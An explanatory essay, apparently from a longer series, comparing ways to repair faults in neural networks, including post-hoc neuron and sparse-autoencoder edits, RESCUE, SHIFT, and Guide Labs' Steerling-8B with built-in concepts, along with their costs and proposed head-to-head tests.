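*RESCUE* (2026) describes a way to repair ordinary language models without naming the fault. The method looks for a small set of parameters associated with recurring failures, such as mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and tunes only those parameters with reinforcement learning. The training rewards both fixing the failures and preserving other behaviour. The researchers report that this improved the target tasks while largely preserving other abilities. A developer can test such a repair on new cases without understanding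 what the parameters represent. Named concepts would be more useful if the developer also needed to know why the model failed or to predict where else it would fail.

### Are ordinary networks already readable?

One reason to build concepts into a model is the belief that an ordinary network's own parts are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief is largely mistaken.

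A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata instead blames architectural problems and weak tools. He retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version.

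He reports similar results for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive or negative side of a neuron's response) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He argues that many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job that then expanded. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

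Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The percentages measure whether people can describe a neuron, but a neuron with a clear description may still be the wrong thing to edit. In the SHIFT experiment, Marks and colleagues found essentially none of Pythia-70M's neurons interpretable, and removing the 55 neurons that mattered most for gender still left worst-group accuracy at 41.5%. Pythia-70M is tiny and old, so this doesn't refute Cammarata. Repeating SHIFT on the neurons of a recent model would be a good test of whether his findings help repair models.

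The Guide Labs team argues the opposite in its technical paper. It says that standard training rewards a model only for its predictions, so nothing ensures that the parts people interpret are the parts the model uses. Researchers have even trained accurate probes on randomised representations. The team thinks post-hoc methods may sometimes work, but aren't guaranteed to.

This is a strong objection to trusting a probe or an SAE without testing it. It is weaker against neurons, which are part of the model's computation, like Steerling-8B's concepts. A neuron still has no name fixed before training, and nobody has trained the network to behave sensibly when a neuron is edited. But developers can test individual edits, as Marks and colleagues did with SHIFT on balanced biographies, where it worked without a guarantee. Steerling-8B's guarantee covers contributions and doesn't ensure that editing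 a concept will fix a fault.

### What building concepts in costs

The Guide Labs team had to label over a trillion tokens and add the concept module, which takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The team calculates that the same design would take up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models. It reports that, averaged across benchmarks, Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power.

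That comparison makes it hard to isolate how much capability is lost by building in concepts. Steerling-8B would probably trail those models anyway because it had less training, and an average can hide larger gaps, such as its 19-point deficit to LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU. The company's scaling experiments are more informative. The team trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without concepts, using computing budgets that varied by a factor of more than a thousand. It found that concepts reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as scale increased. If this holds for much larger models, lost capability is a weak argument against building concepts in, and the expense of labelling is a stronger one.

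Concept labels can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential CBM matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training examples. Radiologists had already graded the concepts, so no additional labelling was needed. On birds, the concept labels led to little or no reduction in training data.

The nine hours of computing for post-hoc repair is trivial next to the 21 days on 320 processors that Steerling-8B's main training run took, although the two aren't directly comparable because someone else had already trained Llama. A developer using SHIFT or Sieve does the work when a fault turns up, and may need new autoencoders and more reading for the next one. With built-in concepts, most of the work comes before anyone knows which faults the model will have. That could be worthwhile for a model that many people will inspect and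 edit over several years, but only if the listed concepts turn out to be relevant to its faults.

### Tests that would settle the comparison

None of the existing head-to-head tests fairly compares repairs with and without built-in concepts. Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models and a standard network on images with swapped backgrounds, but only the concept models had concept labels, and they didn't try to repair either type. Enouen and Galhotra compared ways to repair a concept model, but didn't compare it with an ordinary one. Marks and colleagues compared a concept bottleneck with sparse autoencoder edits on the same language model, but added both after training. Basu and colleagues included a model with built-in concepts, but compared it with a different model that was better at the task.

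For images, a fair test could build both a CBM and an ordinary classifier on the same pretrained network. Researchers would give both the same biased photographs and the same budget for expert time and extra labels. The CBM's users could use their budget to mark concepts, while the classifier's users could label backgrounds and retrain its last layer. Worst-group accuracy on new photographs would show which approach made better use of the budget.

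Guide Labs already has most of what it would need for a similar test on language models, because its scaling experiments produced models with and without built-in concepts using matched amounts of computing. Researchers could train the same fault into both models in a pair, then edit the built-in concepts in one and the SAE features or neurons in the other. They could also try fine-tuning and prompting on both. For each kind of edit, they would need to test a random edit of the same strength as a control and count how many correct answers became wrong.

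The most useful test would hide the fault from the people repairing the model. Readable concept names should help most when nobody knows what to look for, but the researchers in SHIFT knew about gender, and the students using CBDebug had been warned about spurious correlations. With hundreds of hidden faults, some involving concepts on the list and some involving concepts missing from it, researchers could measure how often each team found the cause and how long it took. Cammarata suggests using AI agents to run interpretability experiments at scale, which could make a test this large practical.
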